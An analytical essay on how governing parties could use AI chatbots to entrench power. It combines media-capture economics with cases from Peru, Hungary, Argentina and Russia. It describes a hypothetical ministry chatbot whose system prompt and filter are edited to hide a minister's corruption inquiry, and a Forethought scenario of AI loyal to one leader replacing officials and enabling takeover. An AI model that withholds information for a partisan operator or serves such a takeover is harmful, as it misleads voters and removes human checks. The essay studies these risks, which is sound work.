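# How Incumbent Governments Could Use State-Aligned AI Systems to Entrench Their Power

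## How control of AI systems could help a party stay in office

A state-aligned AI system is one whose answers or refusals favour the people in government, whether because of law, ownership, contracts or the text it learned from. Most of these systems are chatbots, which companies build on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People now use chatbots to find information they once got from newspapers, search engines or clerks. A governing party can influence the answers in ways its rivals cannot. Whether this helps it stay in office is harder to say, because officials would have to succeed in changing the answers, and the answers would then have to change how people vote.

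### The party and the state

The incumbent is the party or leader now in government. The state is the set of institutions, such as ministries, courts and tax offices, that existed before the incumbent took office and will remain after it leaves. European and North American governments promised "a clear separation between the State and political parties" in the *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting* (1990) of the CSCE, a standing conference on European security. They also promised every party access to the media without discrimination.

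Holding office helps a party at the next election even when nobody misbehaves. Ministers get news coverage because of their position, for example when they open new roads. This extra chance of winning is called incumbency advantage. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, the political scientists Levitsky and Way accept that every democracy has some of it, from sources such as patronage jobs, local spending and easier access to media and money. They distinguish this from abuse of state institutions so one-sided that it seriously limits competition. An incumbency advantage is unfair when it comes from using public powers against rivals.

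Entrenchment means making it harder for voters, courts or rivals to remove those in office. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) use the word more broadly, for any political change that someone has made harder than it would or should be, and they argue that ordinary policy can entrench a party as well as election rules can. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. This could help Republicans stay in office without redrawing a district or taking away anyone's vote. A rule about which AI systems the government buys could work in the same way, so it isn't enough to look for entrenchment only in election law. But Levinson and Sachs acknowledge that counting ordinary policy blurs the boundary between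 entrenchment and normal politics, since every party hopes its policies will win it support.

Levitsky and Way call a regime competitive authoritarian when it holds real elections but the incumbent's abuse of state power gives it a significant advantage. Opposition parties in these regimes campaign openly and sometimes win, unlike in China, where they have no legal route to executive power. Levitsky and Way argue that closing a newspaper plainly violates civil liberties, but that a ruling party can control private media through friendly owners and patronage, possibly without violating anyone's rights. Someone checking only for rights violations would miss this kind of control, and would also miss a chatbot that only leaves information out.

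Hungary is the example to keep in mind. Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, placed it in this class because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had used its parliamentary supermajority after 2010 to pack the Constitutional Court, co-opt much of the private media and redraw electoral districts. Fidesz was still the incumbent when Hungarians voted in April 2026. International observers wrote in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that the ruling party's systemic advantages "blurred the line between state and party", and that Hungarian law had no explicit ban on using public office and resources to campaign. (ODIHR is the election-monitoring office of the CSCE's successor organisation.)

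The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a human-rights body, reported in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026) that state-funded mailings echoed the messages of the governing party, Fidesz. Officials also reportedly sent political messages using databases the state had originally set up for public health. On the public news channel M1, the government and Fidesz together got about 65% of the airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while the main challenger, Tisza, got about 29%, mostly negative.

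Fidesz still lost. Tisza won 53.2% of the list vote and 141 of 199 seats, and Orbán conceded that night. People the observers interviewed pointed to rising prices, discontent with public services and an opposition united behind one challenger. Even a large unfair advantage, then, may not decide an election. As PACE noted, the defeat does not show that the contest was fair. Parts of the system Fidesz built also remain in place. The old majority chose the elected members of the National Election Commission, whose terms run to September 2031 unless parliament changes the law or they leave early. The electoral system, which had repeatedly inflated Fidesz's majorities, has now given Tisza, the new incumbent, 71% of the seats.

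### Four places that shape a political answer

The developer of an LLM and the organisation that offers it to users (the operator) can shape its political answers in four places. These differ greatly in cost, in how long a change lasts and in who has access to them.

The earliest point at which a government can intervene is the training text. During pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and each round adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. If the text contains nothing about an event, the finished model cannot describe that event unless somebody supplies the information later. Whoever trains the model from scratch controls the training text directly. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, rate this as the stage where intervention requires the most computing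 power and skill and has the most fundamental effect. Governments can also influence the training text indirectly by shaping what appears on the public web, because developers in other countries collect that text without knowing what they have picked up.

In post-training, the next stage, developers shape what the model says and what it refuses to say. They show it examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written set of principles. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate safety filter to a neutral core. Whoever instructs the raters or writes the principles can bias the answers. That is usually the developer, but anyone with enough computing power, including a ministry's contractor, can download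 and retrain an open-weight model. These changes last, but further training can remove them more easily than changes made in pretraining.

An operator can change a model's answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. For example, the operator might instruct the model that it works for the tax office and should discuss only tax. Adding one sentence can change the political answers of an entire service the same day. Many products also retrieve documents when a user asks a question, and the operator can steer answers in much the same way by choosing those documents.

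The last type of control is the filter, a separate program that checks the question on its way in or the answer on its way out, and blocks or replaces whatever its rules forbid. The model may write a full and accurate answer that the user never sees. Both operators and developers can install filters. Ball and Hackemann group them with standing instructions as the easiest controls to change and the most superficial. An incoming government could delete both on its first day, whereas bias from the training text would remain until somebody built a new model.

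All four can look alike from the outside. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that seeing a bias in a model's output does not show how or why it got there. The bias may come from the raters' preferences, the training text or the training process. If a chatbot will not discuss a minister, the incumbent government may have ordered this last week, or the model may have learned it from years of cautious newspaper coverage, without the government doing anything to the model.

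### Three powers over AI, and their ordinary uses

A government ministry that buys an AI system to run its own chatbot becomes the operator, so it can write the standing instructions and set the filters. A very large customer may also get the developer to change the model that everyone else uses, by making its purchase conditional on the change.

A government can also license AI systems, deciding which models companies may offer the public and on what terms. China's registration system is openly political, requiring generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Licensing gives the government influence in all four places, because companies must make whatever changes approval requires, and the government can keep competing models off the market. A licensing rule can be put to political use even if it doesn't mention politics. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government can stretch a ban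 on "harmful content" to cover dissent, perhaps in the name of national security.

Finally, a government can own or fund a national model, which is one built in the country with the government's money, ownership or direction. These models are often marketed as "sovereign AI". With such a model, the incumbent may have a say over the training text, which buyers and regulators seldom influence directly.

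These powers all have legitimate uses. A tax office has good reason to buy a chatbot that can answer questions outside office hours, and it ought to test the chatbot first. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb would also stop it from discussing a massacre, and few people would give up the first use to prevent the second. Ball and Hackemann do not ask researchers to stop this work, and they use the word "misuse" only for cases that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision.

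Some proposed safeguards against the political misuse of AI would give government a larger role. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the AI research group Forethought, examines a larger danger than slanted chatbots, in which a small group seizes a state by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. This would require AI far more capable than any available when the report appeared, whereas existing chatbots could already spread a political slant to their users. Forethought's remedies include closer state oversight of leading AI developers, along with a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests and the purchase of critical systems from several independent suppliers.

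Neither the existence of a power nor a respectable purpose for it is good evidence of whether a government abuses it. In Hungary, for example, Fidesz created the Sovereignty Protection Office to protect elections from unlawful foreign interference, which PACE calls a legitimate objective. But the people PACE's observers met thought the office served more to stigmatise the opposition, independent media and civil society.

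### The chain from government power to election result

Five things must happen for control of AI to help a party stay in office by influencing what people read and believe, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. A government uses one of its powers. Laws, licences and contracts record this. The history of media capture, in which governments control nominally independent outlets through money, ownership, licences or threats, shows what incumbents have done with similar powers, and economic theory helps to predict when they will bother.
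2. The supplier changes the model. Researchers look for this with model audits, which put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers for slant (a measurable tilt towards one side) and for the refusal rate (the share of questions it declines). Because an audit on its own cannot identify the cause, the useful comparisons are between versions, countries or languages. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, described systematic comparative evidence on how regulation shapes models as scarce.
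3. Citizens or officials meet the changed answers. Usage figures, surveys and purchasing records bear on this.
4. Their beliefs or conduct shift. The best evidence comes from experiments that assign people at random to a slanted or an unslanted chatbot.
5. The shift helps the incumbent. Here there are election results, campaign records and observers' reports, and the inference is weakest, since nobody can rerun an election with the chatbot switched off.

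If, for illustration, each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Strong evidence for one link, such as an audit that finds blatant slant, leaves most of the doubt about the whole chain in place. But an incumbent can try many times and in many services, which can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A party that spends public money on its own promotion also treats its rivals unfairly, even if this changes no votes.

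Suppose a transport ministry buys a chatbot that helps citizens renew driving licences and report potholes, and also answers general questions about the ministry's work. Prosecutors are looking into how the ministry awarded a motorway contract. A month before a national election, a woman renewing her licence asks the chatbot whether the minister is under investigation for corruption.

Suppose a minister's political advisers expect people to ask a government chatbot about an inquiry involving the minister. The contract lets the ministry choose which topics the chatbot may discuss, so the advisers have the ministry add "pending legal matters" to the forbidden topics. An engineer at the supplier then adds a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions and sets a filter to catch the minister's name next to the word "inquiry". This takes an hour and requires no retraining. The plan could fail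 at this stage if the supplier objects, or if the engineer words the instruction so badly that the chatbot answers anyway.

If a ministry's chatbot refuses to discuss a topic, but nearly everyone uses it to ask about licences and potholes, the refusal will probably affect too few people to do much to keep the governing party in office. The effect would be larger if the ministry's staff used the same system to draft letters to the public, because the letters could omit the same information and would reach people who had never opened the chatbot.

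The refusal's effect on her is uncertain. She may finish her renewal and never learn of the inquiry. She may search the web and find it in ten seconds. Or she may find the refusal suspicious and think worse of the minister than she would have after a plain answer. The effect might have been quite different if the chatbot had told her that the allegations were baseless, so we can't infer the effect of silence from an experiment on false reassurance. Even if the silence does sway her, the fifth link holds only if there are enough people like her, open to persuasion and with little other news, in places where the vote is close.

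The ministry can reasonably argue that civil servants should stay out of the campaign. PACE itself recommended that Hungary limit state communication during election periods to neutral public information. Asking the chatbot about an inquiry into an opposition mayor would test this defence. If the chatbot discusses the mayor freely, the defence fails. If it also declines this question, the rule is formally even-handed, but silence about the misuse of public money still tends to favour the party that has had the most public money to spend.

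## Economic and political theory of capturing information suppliers

A minister who wants one chatbot to withhold information about a corruption inquiry needs the help of one supplier. If citizens can just as easily ask six others, the minister needs the help of all seven suppliers, and each could win customers by answering. Economists have studied this problem in newspapers and television, and their models help predict when an incumbent will try to capture its information suppliers and when the attempt will cost too much.

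### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models an incumbent who is either good or bad for voters. Voters can't tell which before the election, because they haven't yet felt the results of the incumbent's policies. If the incumbent is bad, then with probability q all n media outlets obtain proof of it. The outlets cannot invent news, so the incumbent can manipulate them only by paying for their silence.

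The variable a is the audience revenue an outlet would earn if it alone published the proof. If m outlets publish, they split the audience and earn a/m each, and an outlet with no news earns nothing. The incumbent privately offers each outlet a payment for keeping quiet. Besley and Prat count both cash and favours as payment, such as a regulation that helps the owner's other companies. The transaction cost, τ (tau), is what the incumbent must spend to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet. It is high when laws and prosecutors make such favours difficult. The rents of office, r, are everything the incumbent gains by winning re-election.

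One might expect an outlet to accept a/n, the revenue it loses by not publishing alongside everyone else. But a single published report informs every voter, so the incumbent will pay for silence only if every outlet is going to accept. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore work out that the others will stay quiet, and that by refusing it would have the story to itself and earn the full a. Each outlet must get at least that much, which costs the incumbent τa, and silencing all of them costs nτa. Capture is worthwhile if

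n < r/(τa).

If n is equal to or greater than r/(τa), the incumbent offers nothing and the outlets publish.

Suppose a is 10, τ is 1.5 and r is 100. Each outlet then costs 15 to silence, so rents of 100 justify silencing five outlets for 75 but not seven for 105. The threshold is 100/15, or about 6.7 outlets. If each outlet accepted just enough to replace its lost revenue, silencing all seven would cost 7 × 1.5 × 10/7 = 15, the same as silencing one. More outlets make capture more expensive because each must be paid enough to give up what it could earn by breaking the silence.

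The number of outlets also depends on what it costs to open one. In Besley and Prat's model, companies enter the market at a cost c, which covers journalists, equipment and official permits. An honest market then supports about qa/c outlets. With q at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, an entry cost of 0.6 supports eight outlets, which is too many for the government to buy. If licensing rules raise the cost to 1, an honest market supports only five, and capture becomes worthwhile. Six outlets then open instead of five because the prospect of a bribe attracts an extra one, so the number of outlets is a poor measure of independence unless one also knows who pays them.

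Outlets also differ in how much they can find out. When Besley and Prat let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, the incumbent pays off only the better-informed ones, since the rest have no damaging story to withhold. A scandal that only a few outlets can uncover therefore costs little to suppress. A government that can't easily hand out money may offer access instead, such as an exclusive interview. This works only if an interview is worth more to an outlet than a scoop, even when every other outlet gets an interview too, so buying silence with access also becomes harder as the number of outlets grows.

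Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found patterns consistent with the theory. Where the state held a large share of the newspaper market, the chief executive had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where newspaper ownership was concentrated, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years where it was less concentrated. They call this evidence crude and do not interpret it as causal. For instance, long-serving rulers may have had more time to take over newspapers.

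The result about the number of outlets also has limits. Besley and Prat point to other models in which bias comes from reporters' own ideology or from readers who like to have their views confirmed. In those models, more outlets can mean more bias. In their own model, voters who hear no news are indifferent between the incumbent and an unknown challenger, and Besley and Prat assume they keep the incumbent. If voters have some other reason to want a change, paying outlets to stay silent will not keep the incumbent in office.

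### When a government would rather own the supplier

A government can take over a media outlet instead of paying it. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008 working paper, published as a journal article in 2014) examines when a government will prefer takeover to payment. In the model, the government wants citizens to do something that benefits them only if conditions are good, such as joining a rally or voting for the ruling party. A television station reports on conditions, and its bias, b, is the probability that it reports good conditions when they are bad. Citizens know roughly how biased the station is. If it lies too often, they stop watching, and the government loses both influence and advertising revenue.

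The government's preferred bias, with some of the letters changed to avoid a clash with those above, is

b = [ψθ(R − 2) − kA] / [2ψ(1 − θ)],

or zero if this is negative. Here θ is the probability citizens give to good conditions before watching, and R is what the action pays them in good conditions if it costs them 1. The weight ψ (psi) measures how much the government cares about mobilising people compared with money, and A is the size of the advertising market. If the government owns the station, k equals 1. If it pays a private owner, k is the transaction cost, which Gehlbach and Sonin set at 1 or more.

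With θ = 0.3, R = 3, ψ = 10, A = 1 and a transaction cost of 2, a state-owned station misreports bad conditions 14% of the time and a private one 7%. If the advertising market grows by half, the private station becomes too expensive to influence and its bias falls to zero. If the government seizes the station instead, bias rises to about 11%. A larger advertising market can thus reduce bias as long as the government leaves ownership alone, but it also gives the government a stronger reason to seize the station.

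If the government could pay the owner without transaction costs, and had to buy the station at its full value, it would gain nothing from ownership. But governments can force a sale or take a company outright, and Gehlbach and Sonin argue that the amount of reputation and political capital a government loses by doing so has little to do with the company's value. They therefore expect takeovers when advertising is lucrative, when the government badly needs to mobilise people and when it has little to lose from a seizure. They apply the model to Russia, where the Kremlin took control of the television network NTV as advertising revenue was growing fast.

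They also consider two extreme cases of markets with several stations. If viewers regard all the stations as interchangeable, the government must pay each private owner what it could earn by attracting the whole audience, much as Besley and Prat found. If each station has its own separate audience, each is a small monopoly and adding stations gives no protection, because protection depends on how many suppliers a given person could turn to.

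### Rulers who need to look competent

Both models concern governments that want to shape what voters believe, but some rulers could frighten voters instead. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many recent autocrats survive mainly by convincing citizens that they govern well, and that visible violence would undermine that impression. In their data on leaders of non-democracies who held power for at least five years, 62% of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who took office in the 1970s to 16% of the 2000s group.

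This is clearer evidence that force declined than that manipulation replaced it. Guriev and Treisman mention other likely causes of the decline, including the human rights movement and the end of the Cold War. They also note that such rulers can return to open repression, as may have happened in Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models the problem as a game in which the public cannot see whether the ruler is competent, but a smaller, informed elite can. Citizens judge the ruler by their living standards, state propaganda and what the elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite or police. In a 2018 draft of *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman explain that money spent on silencing people cannot support living standards, which are also evidence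 of competence. They expect manipulation to work best in moderately developed countries, because the informed elite is usually too large to silence in the most modern countries and repression is cheaper in the poorest ones.

Incumbents who capture information suppliers still struggle to hide falling living standards, because people see prices for themselves when they shop. Guriev and Treisman, in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, find that an incompetent ruler can last as long as economic shocks are not too large. They count Orbán's Hungary among the informational autocracies, and Fidesz's defeat amid rising prices fits this result, though a single election could have several other explanations. An incumbent should gain more from controlling information about things people can't observe for themselves, such as who won a contract and why.

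### Applying the models to AI suppliers

None of these economists modelled AI companies, so the following is inferred from their results. The number of suppliers, n, is probably smaller than the number of chatbots, because many chatbots are built on another company's model. If a government gets developers to slant the models themselves, ten chatbots built on two models provide only two independent sources.

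Large public contracts lower the transaction cost, τ. A government that already buys from a company can reward it by enlarging or renewing the contract, which is easier than arranging a bribe. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other favours that states can offer AI companies, including subsidies, lenient regulation and priority access to chips, energy and public computing facilities. It also lists ways for companies to resist, such as refusing to comply, moving to another country or lobbying. It classifies these methods and illustrates them with cases, but doesn't measure which side usually prevails.

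Governments can threaten suppliers as well as pay them, but Besley and Prat's model leaves out threats. Suppose the incumbent can credibly threaten each supplier with a loss worth 4, perhaps by delaying a licence. A supplier that would have gained 10 by speaking up now expects to gain only 6. In the earlier example, the price of silencing seven suppliers falls from 105 to 7 × 1.5 × 6 = 63, and capture becomes worthwhile again. If every supplier gives in, the incumbent never has to carry out the threat, so outsiders may see little sign of it.

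Other features of the market make capture more expensive. A company that earns most of its money abroad has more to lose if foreign customers learn that it hides facts for a government, and a domestic contract is a smaller part of its income. This protection is weaker if the company can confine the changed answers to one country. Open-weight models reduce the cost of entry, since a newspaper or a university can offer a chatbot without training a model, and the incumbent cannot pay off everybody who might do so. These models may still carry any slant the original developer put into the weights. Easy switching raises a, because users who get an evasive answer can move to another supplier. A ministry that buys from several suppliers also preserves its own ability to switch.

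Yet *a* may be quite small for a chatbot. A newspaper sells more copies when it breaks a corruption story, but people mostly pay for chatbots to do other things, such as writing code or summarising documents. Few would change supplier over one poor answer about a minister. If so, a company would lose little revenue by staying silent, and a government could buy its silence cheaply.

The capture condition also depends on Besley and Prat's assumption that one honest outlet informs all voters, which is why the incumbent must buy every outlet or none. But a chatbot answers one person at a time, and an honest answer from a small supplier may never reach the users of a large one. An incumbent could then benefit from capturing only the most popular chatbot, and six honest competitors would protect voters less than the formula implies. On the other hand, chatbots seldom uncover scandals themselves.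 If newspapers are free to report the inquiry, censoring the chatbots affects only people who don't come across the news elsewhere. Capturing AI suppliers should therefore help an incumbent most where the press is already weak.

### Gradual erosion of checks, and officials who can refuse

The capture models assume that an incumbent needs other people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can delay, leak or refuse an order they think illegal. If AI systems loyal to one person replaced these staff, that person would no longer depend on people who could refuse.

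The Forethought scenario closest to ordinary politics is what political scientists call backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks one after another. Unlike several of the other scenarios, it doesn't involve a robot army. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them inspect, investigate and prosecute far more, and a leader could direct this effort at opponents. Replacing the officials of an electoral commission would remove people whose job is to stand up to the executive. If the state relied on taxes from AI companies, its leader would also have less economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, a problem already familiar in countries that rely on natural resources.

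Forethought adds that a leader with exclusive access to the best systems would get better advice than any rival on persuasion, alliances and legal loopholes. In its hypothetical scenario, the ruling party wins landslides, and the leader uses a faked foreign cyberattack to justify emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature.

The argument about officials can be put in terms of n, although Forethought does not do so. A plan that requires a thousand officials to keep quiet is risky because any one of them might talk. If an AI system does their work, the incumbent needs only the people who control the system to keep quiet.

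Forethought expects courts, legislators and journalists to insist that government AI follow the law, but doubts that their pressure will always be enough to stop a democracy from installing systems like this. Leaders have real authority to give instructions, the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and emergencies cut scrutiny short. Some abuses also consist of acts that are each lawful. A tax office may be entitled to audit any company, for example, and an AI system that checks each audit separately would find no violation even if all the companies belonged to opposition donors.

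A more serious problem for the argument is that AI might refuse bad orders more reliably than people do. Officials often comply because they fear for their careers, and an AI system has no career to lose. Forethought itself recommends training AI systems to follow the law, as well as its rule against partisan use. Whether automation weakens the check therefore depends on who can change the system's behaviour. If the rule against partisan work only appears in the standing instructions, a minister's staff can delete it in an afternoon, whereas replacing thousands of officials with loyalists takes years. If the developer has trained the refusals into the model, the minister needs the developer's help or a different model.

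A determined leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government alone cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service, that other powerful people would defend arrangements that protect them, and that many leaders would seize power only if given an easy opportunity. This is plausible where suppliers are in a position to refuse, but much less so where the government owns the supplier or is its largest customer.

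Finally, the full scenario needs AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and persuasion. Forethought is unsure how large AI's advantage in those areas would be, and if the opposition can buy the same systems, much of the incumbent's advantage disappears. Replacing officials whose cooperation the government would otherwise need takes far less capable AI. An agency that automates only the clerks who handle complaints or check the electoral roll has lost some of the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

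### Predictions that evidence can test

If price decides whether suppliers give in to a government, companies that depend on one government for much of their revenue are likely to give in more often than companies that earn most of their money abroad. Governments are also likely to focus on the most widely used models and mostly ignore the small ones. If companies with no public contracts and many foreign customers give in just as readily, the reason is something other than price, perhaps fear of losing a licence or an owner's own politics.

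A company that slants its AI system's answers at a government's request has reason to limit the slant to that government's country if it also has foreign customers. If it does, auditors who ask the same question in the same language from several countries should get different answers. Bias inherited from the training text is more likely to vary with the language of the question than with the user's location, so this comparison could help to distinguish it from the effects of government pressure.

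Gehlbach and Sonin's results imply that state-owned models will usually be more slanted than private ones under the same government, and that the gap will narrow when the government most needs to mobilise people. An auditor who tested both kinds every month should therefore see the private models move towards the state-owned ones as an election approaches. It would count against the theory if the gap stayed the same or widened.

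Guriev and Treisman describe rulers who want to appear competent. AI models aligned with such rulers should therefore refuse questions or slant answers more often on corruption, the economy and public services than on ideology. China's "socialist core values" rule is much broader, so models approved under it may show a different pattern. Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* also predicts that rulers who rely on censorship will devote a larger share of their spending to censorship and propaganda when the economy is doing badly.

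The claim about officials is the hardest to check, because an improper order that nobody resists may leave no public trace. One could count leaks, formal objections and court challenges at agencies that have automated a task and at similar agencies that haven't. But a lower count could mean either that the agency had stopped receiving improper orders or that nobody was left to object. In Besley and Prat's model, once politicians can choose how much to steal, a country without scandals may likewise have either a very independent press or a very obedient one.

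## What happened when governments captured newspapers and television

Most evidence of media capture is indirect, because people who bribe the media seldom keep records. Peru is an exception. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of the secret police, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, had many of them sign receipts or contracts, and filmed the meetings so that he could threaten anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) compiles the amounts he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

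### The price of a television channel in Peru

Montesinos spent less than $300,000 a month on the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress. He paid judges about $250,000 a month, though this total is partly a guess because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for some of the judges he bribed. He paid television channels more than $3 million a month, including $1.5 million to the most-watched channel. Another channel sold him control of its news for $500,000 a month, under a contract that let him review each day's programmes before they aired and barred any mention of candidates without his written approval.

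McMillan and Zoido explain the gap in bribes partly by how many people Montesinos had to buy. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority and could choose among 69 opposition members, so none of them could demand much. On the Supreme Court, three judges out of five were enough. But Montesinos needed every widely watched channel, because any one that refused could report damaging news on its own, as in Besley and Prat's model.

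The other part of the explanation is what economists call common knowledge. People who learn of an abuse usually protest only if they expect many others to join them, and a television broadcast lets each viewer know that everyone else has heard too. McMillan and Zoido doubt that channel owners took more persuading than judges only because they were richer, since the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

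Montesinos could also threaten. After Channel 2 began investigating the secret police in 1997, the government stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a channel, so a compliant judge handed control to shareholders friendlier to the government. Ivcher later said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. The punishment set off demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution of protest. Montesinos never did the same to another channel.

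These prices show how much Montesinos thought television mattered, but not how much it affected voters. He misjudged Channel N, a cable service with only tens of thousands of subscribers and the one private television channel he had not bought. He said he didn't care about its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, which printed 80,000 copies, because he was worried about a channel that reached two million people. In September 2000, Channel N began repeatedly airing a leaked video of Montesinos paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides. Activists showed it on large screens in the streets, the channels he had bought started broadcasting it too, and the government collapsed.

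In Besley and Prat's model, one honest outlet informs every voter, so leaving Channel N alone should have brought the regime down much earlier. But Channel N had already been the only channel to air an opposition candidate's press conference, and Montesinos could still boast of the event, "It never existed." An honest outlet with a small audience mattered only once its material spread, and a film of a man taking money is far more convincing than a printed allegation. The regime was also weak by then, after slow growth and a blatantly rigged election. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, stayed in office after the release of similarly damaging recordings in the same year.

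### Advertising and front pages in Argentina

Most governments can reward a newspaper by buying advertising instead of paying bribes. Government advertising is legal and often useful, so a researcher has to work out whether it also buys favourable coverage. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, tried to do this for Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. They measured the total front-page space each newspaper gave each month to corruption in the national government of the day, and compared it with the government's advertising in that newspaper that month.

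The obvious difficulty is political affinity. A left-wing government may advertise in a left-wing newspaper to reach its readers, and the newspaper may go easy on the government out of sympathy, with no bargain between them. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore estimated an equation of this form:

coverage = α × advertising + newspaper effect + month effect + newspaper–president effect + error

Here α is the change in front-page coverage associated with an extra million pesos of advertising. The newspaper effect controls for each newspaper's lasting habits, and the month effect for anything that affects all four newspapers at once, such as a major scandal. The newspaper–president effect gives each pairing of a newspaper and a president its own baseline. The estimate of α therefore relies on variation within each pairing, where political sympathy is unlikely to change much from month to month.

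Including the newspaper–president effect changes α from −1.99 to −0.87, so affinity probably accounts for about half of the original association. Even with the effect included, an increase of one standard deviation in monthly government advertising, about 260,000 pesos, was associated with 0.23 of a front page less coverage of government corruption. The association disappeared when Di Tella and Franceschelli looked at scandals involving the police, the church and trade unions, as one would expect if the government was paying to protect itself. They found no robust link between advertising and how quickly a newspaper reported a scandal, so the newspapers seem to have run the stories but given them less space.

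But this is a correlation, and it weakens to −0.53 when each pairing is allowed its own trend over time. Di Tella and Franceschelli say they can't rule out some innocent explanations. The government may dislike placing its advertisements next to stories about bribery, or a scandal may sell so many copies that private advertisers crowd the government out. Their method would also miss any bias that all four newspapers shared equally.

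### Hungary, where connections changed overnight

Hungary offers a better test because several outlets suddenly gained or lost their connection to the government. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, used these breaks to study a favour exchange, a bargain in which a government gives a firm contracts or advertising and the firm gives political support. The central figure is Lajos Simicska, Viktor Orbán's college roommate, whose business group owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*. As a benchmark they took private advertisers, who also wanted to reach the public but had less reason to reward Orbán's friends. Szeidl and Szucs's 2017 draft gives these figures:

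| Event | Advertising by state-owned firms | Advertising by private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's group buys billboard companies in 2009, and the right wins the 2010 election | Share on those billboards rises from 30% to over 80% | Stays below 30% |
| Simicska's group buys the free newspaper *Metropol* in 2011 | *Metropol*'s share of print advertising rises from 20% to 50% in one month | Stays low |
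| Simicska falls out with Orbán in February 2015 | Share in his two dailies falls from 60% to 20% | Does not change |

Readers don't change their habits in a month, so a change in audience can't explain the jump at *Metropol*. Shared conservative values can't easily explain the billboards, which carry no articles.

Coverage changed too. After the break with Orbán, the share of *Magyar Nemzet*'s articles that covered corruption scandals rose from the low level of another right-wing daily to the much higher level of the left-wing one. The reverse happened at Origo, one of the two leading news portals, after a business group connected to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016. State-owned firms advertised there more, and its corruption coverage fell relative to that of a similar portal.

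Simicska's newspaper might have turned on the government even if it had kept its advertising, because he was furious with Orbán. In the 2021 article, Szeidl and Szucs use a statistical model to separate an owner's own politics from the exchange of favours, and they find that both mattered. They also find that advertising affects who owns media companies, because it makes the companies more profitable for investors who support the government.

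The draft estimates that giving a connected outlet one dollar of advertising cost the government about $1.90. This measures τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model, and suggests that Fidesz was willing to waste much public money on loyalty. After the break, several investors without close ties to one another controlled the friendly outlets, which Szeidl and Szucs compare to divide and rule. 444.hu's *The Art of Media War* (2022) describes how the government also decided who received regional radio frequencies, while the media authority blocked unwelcome mergers.

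### From coverage to votes

None of this shows that captured media win votes. To measure the effect on voting, researchers need to compare places that differ in what people can watch but are otherwise alike. Such places are hard to find because towns with good television reception may also be richer or more urban.

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared the results in areas with and without the signal, adjusting for observable differences between the areas. They argue that the remaining differences in reception were largely accidental. They estimate that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the major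 opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

An unobserved difference between the areas could still distort these figures, so survey evidence is a useful check. In a 2009 version of the study, Enikolopov and colleagues report that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. This makes it less likely that the channel just attracted people who already opposed the government. NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched much more television.

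Many voters also seem to have decided late. In the survey data that Enikolopov and colleagues used, 11% of respondents intended to vote for Unity, the pro-government party, and 28% later said they had, although different numbers of people answered the two questions. A single channel would probably sway fewer voters in a country with settled party loyalties and more than one independent broadcaster.

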